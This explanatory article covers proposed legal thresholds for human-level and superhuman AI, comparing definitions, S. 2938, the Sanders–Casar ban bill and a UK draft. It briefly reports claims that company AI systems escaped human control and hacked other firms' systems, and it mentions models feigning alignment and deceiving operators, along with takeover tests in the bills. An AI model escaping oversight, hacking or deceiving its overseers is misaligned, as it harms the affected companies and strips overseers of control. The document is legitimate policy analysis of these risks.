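# Human-level and superhuman AI as a legal threshold: how it is defined, measured and declared

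## What is a capability trigger, and why would anyone want one?

A capability trigger is a rule that imposes a duty once an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches a stated level of ability. The duty can range from reporting to a regulator to complying with a ban. Legislators and campaigners in several countries have proposed triggers based on human ability. These would require a licence to build a machine that thinks at least as well as people do, or ban building one.

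Such proposals use two terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that roughly matches human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that clearly exceeds human ability across nearly all of them. Neither term has an agreed definition, and small differences in wording greatly change which systems qualify.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of the higher level as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and social skills among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, although they can do things that no individual can. Bostrom argued that they are not intellects and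 that in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, contains a much-quoted definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI later became a term in the company's contract with Microsoft. The charter compares AI with humans in general, rather than with the best humans, as Bostrom does. It considers only paid work, and only most of that, so a machine could meet the definition without any gift for wisdom or friendship.

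Legal scholars have not settled on one usage either. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, uses "superintelligence" to mean AI agents that generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, which is close to what OpenAI meant by AGI. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, follows Bostrom more closely and requires capacities beyond those of humans in almost all meaningful fields. A statute that used the word without defining it would leave a court to choose between these meanings.

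### The pieces of a trigger clause

Apart from its subject, a trigger clause is an ordinary legal threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. To work in practice, a clause needs more than that: a property that matters, a sign of that property, a cut-off, someone who decides, a duty, and a way out of the duty.

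The rule for very large online platforms in the European Union's Digital Services Act has all six. The table compares it with an AI example from the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an essay that argues for promises of the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place".

| Piece | Very large online platforms | Weapons advice from an AI model |
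|---|---|---|
| Property that matters | Power to spread harm through a whole society | Power to guide a malicious user to a weapon of mass destruction |
| Sign | Monthly active users in the EU | The model's results in tests |
| Cut-off | 45 million users | A substantial chance that the user would succeed |
| Who decides | The European Commission | The developer, or a regulator if the promise becomes law |
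| Duty | Yearly risk assessments and independent audits | No release, or even storage, without strong safeguards |
| Way out | A full year below 45 million | Safeguards that work |

A law can use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the property it is concerned with. The EU counts a platform's users because they are countable, even though a platform with 45 million users may be harmless and one with a million may be very harmful. In AI law the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and that President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set its reporting line at 10^26. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares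 three possible bases for a threshold. Compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger. Capability is a better guide but harder to measure. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal in theory but are still highly unreliable.

Signs also become visible at different times. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas test results exist only after development and effects on society only after release. A duty about how to train a model therefore cannot depend on the finished model's test results.

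The cut-off can be fixed or can move as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors examine general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so its cut-off rises with the industry. A human-level cut-off stays roughly fixed. Once the technology has passed it, each new generation puts more systems above it, including cheap ones, and a rule meant for a handful of extraordinary machines ends up covering ordinary products. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lawmakers be able to change whatever threshold they set.

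The platform rule relies on designation, a formal decision that a named system or company falls under a rule. Without one, each company has to judge its own case. Citing New York's experience with an earlier AI rule, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that compliance may nearly disappear when the regulated company alone determines whether a rule covers it. In the United States, the wording of the statute also matters more than it used to. Aspen Digital notes in a 2026 handbook on legal definitions of AI that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision significantly weakened federal agencies' authority to interpret statutory terms, so Congress can no longer leave a vague definition for an agency to fix.

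### From a test to a ban

The duties in current proposals range from mild to drastic. Testing comes first, since most other duties depend on its results. Reporting duties, like those in the Biden order, require a developer to tell the government what it is doing but don't require it to stop. Safeguards come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its developer would respond with tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

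A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress in September 2026 combines the heavier duties. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, which amounts to licensing. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would apply to every person and entity, and would cover both developing and deploying such a system.

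OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger might be a forecast of "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but the charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles give AGI less prominence. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects "periods" in which it will need to work with governments and rival projects on serious safety problems before it proceeds further, but it states no condition that would start such a period.

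Many companies have nonetheless accepted capability triggers, at least in their written policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the evaluation organisation METR of twelve published company safety policies. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. The leading companies' thresholds concern particular dangerous skills, such as cyberattack or help with biological weapons, and are much narrower than a trigger based on whether a machine is as intelligent as a person.

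### Why agree on a line in advance

Supporters argue first that a capability trigger limits the burden of regulation, because a duty that starts at a stated ability exempts everyone below it. The Carnegie Endowment essay emphasizes this point, arguing that its weapons commitment would lower the risk without affecting models that lack the ability. Regulators can also focus their limited attention on a few developers.

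Triggers also allow people who disagree about the future to sign the same text. Someone who expects dangerous AI next year will expect the safeguards to apply then, while someone who thinks it will never come will expect to pay for little more than some tests. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude, and that a predefined threshold settles who acts and how without anyone having to predict when it will be reached. Triggers also help developers plan, because a company that expects to reach the threshold in two years knows what security it must have by then.

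A trigger written in advance may also help because people grow used to whatever has already happened. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines that companies had pledged in 2020 to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. The post argues that AI models have since done or nearly done everything on its list, so companies should pause now. The exercise suggests that people are less likely to shift a threshold if they write it down. It gives weaker support for any particular threshold, because the conditions were chosen in hindsight and, as the post admits, nobody knows which safeguards would be appropriate. Without a workable "then", a trigger leaves open how the pause would end.

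*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the same logic to states. Governments would agree now on commitments that take effect when someone finds "red-line" capabilities in a leading system, and the paper expects signatories to check on one another out of self-interest. It also raises the objection that this means racing towards dangerous capabilities and hoping to stop just short of them. The usual reply is to add a buffer, as in the Carnegie proposal, where the duty can begin when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is near. The size of the buffer needed depends on how fast abilities grow between tests, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that they can emerge abruptly.

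They also doubt that writing down a threshold settles much alone. Disagreement over where the threshold lies, or whether a system has crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations. Company practice supports their doubt. Anterola and colleagues compared thresholds for cyberattack and found that OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders have difficulty checking whether a model has crossed either one.

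### A yes-or-no duty, a many-sided ability

Most risks vary continuously, but a threshold divides them into two categories. US law treats a bank as systemically important and subjects it to heightened scrutiny once it has $250 billion in assets, even though a bank with $249 billion is hardly safer. Legislators can accept that arbitrariness because assets are measured on a single scale.

Mental ability has no single scale. In 2025 leading AI systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks, a pattern that AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) calls "jagged" performance. A legal clause must therefore combine many scores into a yes or a no, and the result depends heavily on how it combines them. If a machine has to beat people at every task, one persistent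 weakness can delay the legal duty indefinitely. If one task is enough, a pocket calculator qualifies because it beats people at arithmetic. Bostrom's "practically every field" comes close to requiring every task. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" requires a majority, so someone has to list the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

Drafters can draw the line too narrowly or too broadly. Aspen Digital found that, in every family of AI definitions it examined, a narrow boundary is easy to evade and a broad one covers ordinary software. A badly chosen indicator can make both errors at once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a threshold based on the number of employees, which might miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer of very influential models, and catch a huge firm in another industry that is only trying AI out.

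Testing can also cause both errors. A model that seems to lack an ability may show it when given different prompts or better tools, so the result depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model may also pass a test because it has memorised similar tasks, then fail on a new one.

How much of one error to accept in order to avoid the other depends on the duty. Let p be the probability that a system really has the dangerous property, C the cost of imposing the duty on a harmless system, and L the harm that follows if a dangerous system goes free. Suppose, generously, that the duty works. Imposing it then wastes (1 − p)C on average, and holding back costs pL. Imposing the duty is the better choice when pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

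p > C / (C + L).

If L is 99 times C, a p just above 1% is enough to justify acting. If L and C are equal, p must exceed 50%. A reporting duty has a small C, so a crude proxy that catches many harmless systems may be good enough, and Koessler and colleagues recommend compute as a first filter for this purpose. A ban or an order to destroy a system has a very large C, so only a very large L can justify it on thin evidence. Supporters of a ban believe L is that large. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, told its sponsors that an "existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely outcome of the present course. Critics who think the danger is smaller, or the lost benefits greater, will want a much higher p before the state intervenes. Because nobody can yet estimate p or L with much confidence, Koessler and colleagues recommend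 that companies rely primarily on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set them.

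## What do the bills on superintelligence say?

Three bills, two in the US Congress and one in the British Parliament, define superintelligence in detail. One American bill would only require officials to study it. The other American bill and the British one would ban it and restrict weaker systems that might lead to it. Most developers would come under these bills through a count of computing operations, a list of warning signs or a list of dangerous skills, rather than through the definition of superintelligence.

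### S. 2938: superintelligence as a subject of study

S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is the oldest of the three. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025 to set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

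- It can work well on its own for long periods, pursuing broad goals in open-ended environments.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making and learning.
- It has at least the potential to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control, with "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

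The comparison with humans sets a low bar for superintelligence. A machine only has to match people at most tasks, so AGI would pass. The other two characteristics narrow the definition. Under S. 2938, a system that outperforms every living scientist would not be a superintelligence if it needed new instructions each hour. A system with ordinary human ability could qualify if it worked unattended for months and could rewrite its own code.

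The words about easy modification stop a developer from escaping the definition by switching off a model's memory or its access to tools. But the bill does not define "easily", which could mean an afternoon's work with free software or several weeks of retraining. The clause on self-modification is even vaguer, because many systems that write code have some potential to alter the software they run on, and experts would disagree about which of them pose an unprecedented risk to humanity.

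This vagueness would not affect companies' duties, which apply to any developer of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. (A later section discusses where that figure comes from and how well it works.) Such a developer must take part in the testing programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A company comes under the bill as soon as it takes steps to start a training run of that size. If it refuses to cooperate, it may not deploy the system and owes at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum.

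A developer must let officials test its model, but it could release the model even if their report was alarming. The officials look for signs of "adverse AI incidents", such as loss of control or attempts to deceive operators, and give the developer a formal report on the risks they find. "Deploy" covers only giving outsiders access, so the deployment ban would not stop a company from using an untested model in its own research, although the company would still have to take part in the programme.

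The programme's instructions require officials to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. If it "seems likely to arise", officials must also draw up options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with an assessment of how close the tested systems come to superintelligence, and would update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. None of the duties on companies depends on the bill's definition of superintelligence.

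This design lets a developer know before training whether the bill applies, and it postpones the argument about what superintelligence is until someone has collected evidence. It also makes the definition of an advanced system hard to change. The Secretary of Energy may propose a better one, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists two cosponsors and no action since the day the bill was introduced, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

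### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: either of two tests

Sanders and Casar announced their bill, now S. 5493, on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. Their reasons came largely from that summer's news. In a press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they pointed to admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. They also quoted earlier promises by the three companies to halt or delay work if the technology outran their safeguards. They presented the bill, which would turn a voluntary capability trigger into a compulsory one, as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

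The sponsors' summary and press reports on the full text give the bill's terms. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, a system is a superintelligence if it meets either of two tests. It meets the first if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it until they do. It meets the second if it can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Much of the first test follows S. 2938, which also requires long autonomous operation and self-modification. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, meeting the first test is enough for a permanent ban.

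Because of the word "match", a bill named after superintelligence would also ban AGI. A machine that equals people at a broad range of office work and surpasses them at nothing would be illegal to build. The sponsors do not seem to have settled on this. Their press release of the same day describes the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", and journalists who covered the text three weeks later did not mention matching. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), both use "exceeds".

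If these reports follow the bill's wording closely, the sponsors narrowed the definition by requiring a machine to beat people rather than match them, and to do so at most tasks rather than a broad range of them. On a list of 100 mental tasks, a machine that equals people at 40 and does worse at the other 60 could meet the summary's definition, since 40 tasks might well count as a broad range. Under the later wording, it would have to beat people at more than 50.

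The narrower definition may make little difference, because the bill also bans systems that display a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, says the term covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and that the bill lists six. The bill prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them, including deployment inside a company. The first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

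Some of these are much weaker signs of superintelligence than others. Few chemists would call a program superintelligent for helping to design a nerve agent. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, so unless the bill qualifies the item on deception, it covers software that nobody considers dangerous. Listing precursors still has an advantage over comparing a machine with humanity as a whole, because a tester can check one skill at a time and a developer can't avoid coverage by pointing to tasks at which its system is still weak.

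Reason argues that the list would outlaw models that the leading companies already run. When the sponsors announced the bill, they described today's models as able to hack into computers and to automate research into smarter AI. Company figures also support Reason's argument. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic reported that the share of its internal AI research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

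A defendant could reply that automating a quarter of the work is not the same as automating "the process". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly distinguishes delegating tasks to AI from automating them, and automating tasks from automating the whole process, in which he thinks people still do the work that is hard to specify. But prosecutors could instead rely on the bill's phrase "greatly accelerate". In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. Reason concedes that lawyers could argue over whether a doubling is "great", but a company facing criminal charges would not want to depend on winning that argument.

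Reason treats the inclusion of today's best models as a mistake, but the sponsors may well intend it, since they argue that companies have already lost control of such models. Casar has also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to "medical breakthroughs". For both to hold, a new agency would have to separate the dangerous skills from the useful ones inside the same general-purpose model. Under the sponsors' summary, the agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities", which suggests that a company could make a banned system lawful by retraining it.

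Stan reports that the bill's temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938. The pause would begin at once and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The pause has no fixed end date, so a Congress or president unwilling to fund the department could prolong it indefinitely.

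The maximum prison term is 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the right to do business. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Because possession is also banned, the penalties could affect people outside the leading companies, such as a university group that keeps a copy of an open model despite clear signs that it is good at hacking.

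In September, the Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban and called for a more measured approach. S. 5493 and S. 2938 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The UK bill: a definition by effects

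The British bill does not compare AI with humans. ControlAI, a non-profit group that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it to Parliament in September 2026. The group's full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, predates Sobel's presentation, so the version before Parliament may differ in detail.

The British draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This definition is based on the effects a system could have on people or institutions, regardless of how intelligent the system is. The takeover test in the Sanders–Casar bill is also effect-based, but that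 bill also includes a comparison with humans, which the British draft lacks.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier, similar proposal that the group worked on with Sobel for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres as a last resort in an AI emergency. It defined superintelligence as AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system must be able to do all three to meet this definition, and must compromise security autonomously, whereas the later draft requires only serious damage to British security and does not require the system to act alone.

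Because the draft defines superintelligence by its effects, a court doesn't have to decide which humans a machine must outperform. A machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician stays legal as long as it cannot disable the army or the police. But the definition also covers tools that nobody would call superintelligent. Suppose a foreign intelligence service uses adaptive malware to paralyse the police's communications. The malware adapts in ways its makers did not fully specify, which is all the draft requires of an "AI system". Because it also makes an authority ineffective, it could count as a superintelligence under the draft's wording.

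The answer depends on Britain's defences as well as on the machine. A model that could paralyse the police this year might not be able to next year, after they have repaired their networks. Testers can't let a model attack the real armed forces, so experts would have to infer from simulations what it might achieve.

The draft relies heavily on precursors because they are easier to observe and appear earlier. It sorts them into resources, skills and "accelerants", and treats each group differently.

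| Precursor | What the draft covers | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity built for AI | Suppliers that the minister designates record who uses it, how much and, where they know, for what |
| Skills | Cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring money, developing high-risk technology | Developers take precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | An outright ban |

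The Home Secretary could add to each group by regulation. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", with no meaningful human direction over the steps that matter. The system still counts as independent if a person merely carries out its instructions. The precautions would include filtering training data and ensuring that training does not reward the dangerous behaviour. They would also have to address harmless abilities that carry over into dangerous ones, such as programming skill that can be used for hacking.

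Two of the skills are close to things that companies sell. A security firm may train an AI agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weak points. The same agent could break into other networks without permission, and deliberately improving that skill counts as facilitating superintelligence, a crime under the draft. The draft does not allow good intentions as a defense. An agent that earns money by trading or running an online shop raises a similar difficulty if it can earn enough to buy computing power or hire people.

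The ban on automated research has a more precise boundary. It applies when AI systems carry out AI research to a substantial extent with "material autonomy", which means that they influence the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. A company may therefore let AI write the code for an experiment that a researcher has approved, but may not let it choose the next experiment without a person's approval. The British draft bans the activity, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill bans systems that are able to automate or greatly accelerate research. Under the British draft, the same model could therefore be legal in one laboratory and part of a crime in another, and a company could comply by changing how it uses the model rather than destroying it. However, approval can become a formality when a person has to sign off on hundreds of stages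 a day.

### Recklessness, emergency orders and penalties

Few companies would admit to building a superintelligence on purpose, and most would probably sincerely deny it. So the British draft also makes it a crime to act with reckless disregard for the risk of developing a superintelligence or helping someone else develop one. Normally a prosecutor would have to prove that the risk was substantial, which is difficult when experts disagree about how close superintelligence is. The draft instead includes a legal presumption that the risk was substantial.

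Suppose a company trains a general programming model and its ability to hack without help rises sharply. If an expert in testing AI would consider the rise meaningful on the evidence available at the time, the rise is "material", and the law presumes a substantial risk. The prosecutor must still show that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. If the company skipped a required precaution connected with the risk, that failure establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption of substantial risk has no such exception, so a court would have to decide whether a defendant may rebut it.

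The court must also consider whether the company ignored warnings or test results and whether it took extra precautions, but precautions count only if they aimed to prevent a superintelligence. A company would get no credit for building an excellent facility to contain one. This follows from the draft's aim of preventing superintelligence altogether, but it removes a legal reason to spend money on containment when a company may not know what its next model can do.

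The presumption makes the law usable because it replaces an unanswerable question about the future with a question about test results. It also stretches the meaning of recklessness. Progress in AI tends to improve many skills together, so a developer of general-purpose models would trigger the presumption repeatedly and would depend on its record of precautions each time. The draft softens this a little by requiring that the burden of the precautions be proportionate to the risk and that the government set up a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution does not keep people from reporting accidents.

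The Home Secretary could also issue an emergency direction without alleging any crime. The minister must reasonably believe that the direction is necessary and that a precursor skill in a system has reached, or is approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security. The minister does not have to decide whether the system is a superintelligence. The direction can require the developer to stop an activity, restrict the use of a system or take other proportionate steps. It lasts up to six months, and the minister may renew it after a review and a statement to Parliament. A direction can apply to a single model at one company, whereas the kill-switch amendment was aimed at data centres.

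An individual who developed or deployed a superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it continued. The court would have to order that the relevant models, code, data and hardware be forfeited, and then destroyed unless investigators needed them as evidence. Automating AI research would carry the same penalties, whether or not anyone had come close to building a superintelligence. Defying an emergency direction would carry up to two years in prison.

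The draft also contains an error that suggests haste. It makes it an offence to ignore the required precautions, but the clause that sets the fine refers to the wrong subsection, which covers the minister's duty to review the rules. As written, the fine applies to no offence. Parliamentary lawyers could correct this quickly, but they would need longer to decide whether an engineer should risk life imprisonment over an improvement in hacking.

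Sobel's bill may never become law. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP without government sponsorship. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. In an earlier written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and superintelligence, but wrote that the government must take the possibility seriously. He gave the job of collecting evidence to the AI Security Institute, the government's testing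 body.

Sobel has also called for the government to make superintelligence a national security priority and to put AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. More than 125 parliamentarians have joined him in recognising superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. They also support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, although that does not commit them to the wording of this bill.

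### One system under three bills

Imagine a system trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its developer compares it with skilled professionals on 100 mental tasks, and everyone accepts the choice of tasks and professionals. The system does better than the professionals on 35 tasks, equally well on 25 and worse on 40. It is very good at designing machine-learning experiments and at breaking into computer networks, which it can do without help. It is poor at long projects because it loses track of its goal after a day or two, and a person has to plan the next stage. The developer uses the system to speed up its own research, and a researcher approves every stage.

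| Question | S. 2938 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | UK draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a superintelligence? | No | Probably yes under the summary, probably no under the wording in press reports | Only if its hacking could seriously damage national security by disabling the authorities |
| Which other clause applies? | More than 10^26 operations | Precursor characteristics and the pause | Cyberattack skill |
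| May the company build it? | Yes | No | Not if it set out to improve the hacking or was reckless about the risk |
| May the company release it? | Yes, if it cooperates with testing | No | Yes, unless it is a superintelligence or the minister orders a stop |

Under S. 2938, the system meets the human-comparison criterion because it matches or exceeds people at 60 of the 100 tasks, but it is not a superintelligence because it cannot work for long stretches. The company must let the Department of Energy test the system because of the amount of compute used to train it. If the company had achieved the same results with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would have had no obligations to the department.

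The Sanders–Casar bill would make it illegal for the company to build or even possess the system, because the system can hack into computers and greatly accelerates AI research. Either characteristic is enough. Whether the system also meets the bill's general definition depends on the wording. Sixty tasks are surely a broad range, so it meets the definition in the summary, but 35 are too few if the bill requires a system to beat people at most tasks. The takeover test probably doesn't apply, as disempowering humanity would be a long project.

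In Britain the first question would be how much damage the system's hacking could do to the police, the armed forces and the rest of the state. Its trouble with long projects matters only if such an attack would take more than a day or two. If experts conclude that it could not do serious damage, the company then has to explain how the system became so good at hacking. If the company trained it for that purpose, it has committed a crime. If the skill emerged from general training, the presumption of substantial risk applies, and the case depends largely on the company's precautions. The company's use of the system for research is legal because a person approves each stage. The Home Secretary could still order the company to stop using the system.

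Now suppose the company adds a memory tool that lets the system work on a project for a month. S. 2938 might now classify it as a superintelligence, if it could also escape control by changing itself, but the company's duties would not change. The system was already illegal under the Sanders–Casar bill. It could become a superintelligence under the British bill without the company training a new model, because it may be able to carry out attacks in a month that it could not in two days.

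In this example the ability to automate research matters more than any definition of superintelligence, and Casar's latest plans reflect this. In November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. Narayanan, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, also thinks a fully closed loop of self-improvement is a more workable target for regulation than superintelligence. But when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which according to Reason mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The British draft comes closer to a definition by requiring a person to approve each stage of the research.

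## Which people must a machine match, and at which tasks?

A court can't apply the term "human-level" until someone has specified which people the machine must match, at which tasks, at how many of those tasks, and at what cost and speed. S. 2938 refers to "most domains or tasks" and the Sanders–Casar summary to "a broad range" of them, but neither specifies which humans to use for comparison or how long the machine may take. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, rejects "human-level" as a definition because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and because there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining the results.

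The choice of people and tasks can determine whether a machine counts as human-level before anyone examines the machine. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim held under only one of five families of definitions, the one based on performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under three others, and it could not be settled under the fifth, which is based on paid work, without evidence that AI was replacing workers.

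### From the average adult to a whole organisation

Definitions that sound alike can compare machines with very different people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one that requires a machine to do most professions as well as a "typical human", and another that requires it to match the best professionals at virtually all mental tasks. A high percentile also means little unless the comparison group is stated. If one adult in 200 is a lawyer, a machine could draft contracts better than 99% of adults and still be worse at it than every lawyer.

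Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", a framework by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), compares a machine with adults who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of these adults, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The lowest level, "Emerging", requires a machine only to equal or slightly surpass an unskilled person.

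This avoids absurd results, such as counting a machine that knows a few words of Finnish as human-level because most of the world's adults know none. But the framework has no general rule for deciding who is skilled. In mathematics, the skilled group could be everyone who passed school algebra or everyone who publishes proofs.

Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter to their Exceptional level. Read literally, though, "outperform humans" would also cover a machine slightly better than the typical worker, which would be barely above their Competent level. If a law used the charter's wording, one judge could set the threshold at the 51st percentile and another at the 99th without either misreading the law.

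A later Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), instead proposes comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Three of its authors also worked on the earlier framework. A single sample can take all the tests, which is far more practical than recruiting skilled adults for each task. It also sets a lower standard for rare skills, so the contract-drafting machine would score very well.

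A comparison with the best person in the world is harder to carry out. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile for their top example because the uncertainty in a sample's maximum is difficult to estimate. Even a good sample probably misses some of what people can do, so they would want further checks before drawing conclusions from such a comparison. A law that required a machine to beat "all humans" would therefore rest on a comparison with people who had never been tested.

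Some definitions compare AI with groups of people rather than individuals. OpenAI's five-tier scale of progress includes AI that does the "work of an organization" (Fortune, 2024). In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a still higher bar for superintelligence. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. An AI that only equalled a human expert across a broad set of tasks would not qualify, although they concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. Bostrom's bar is far lower, since he compares AI with the best single human brain.

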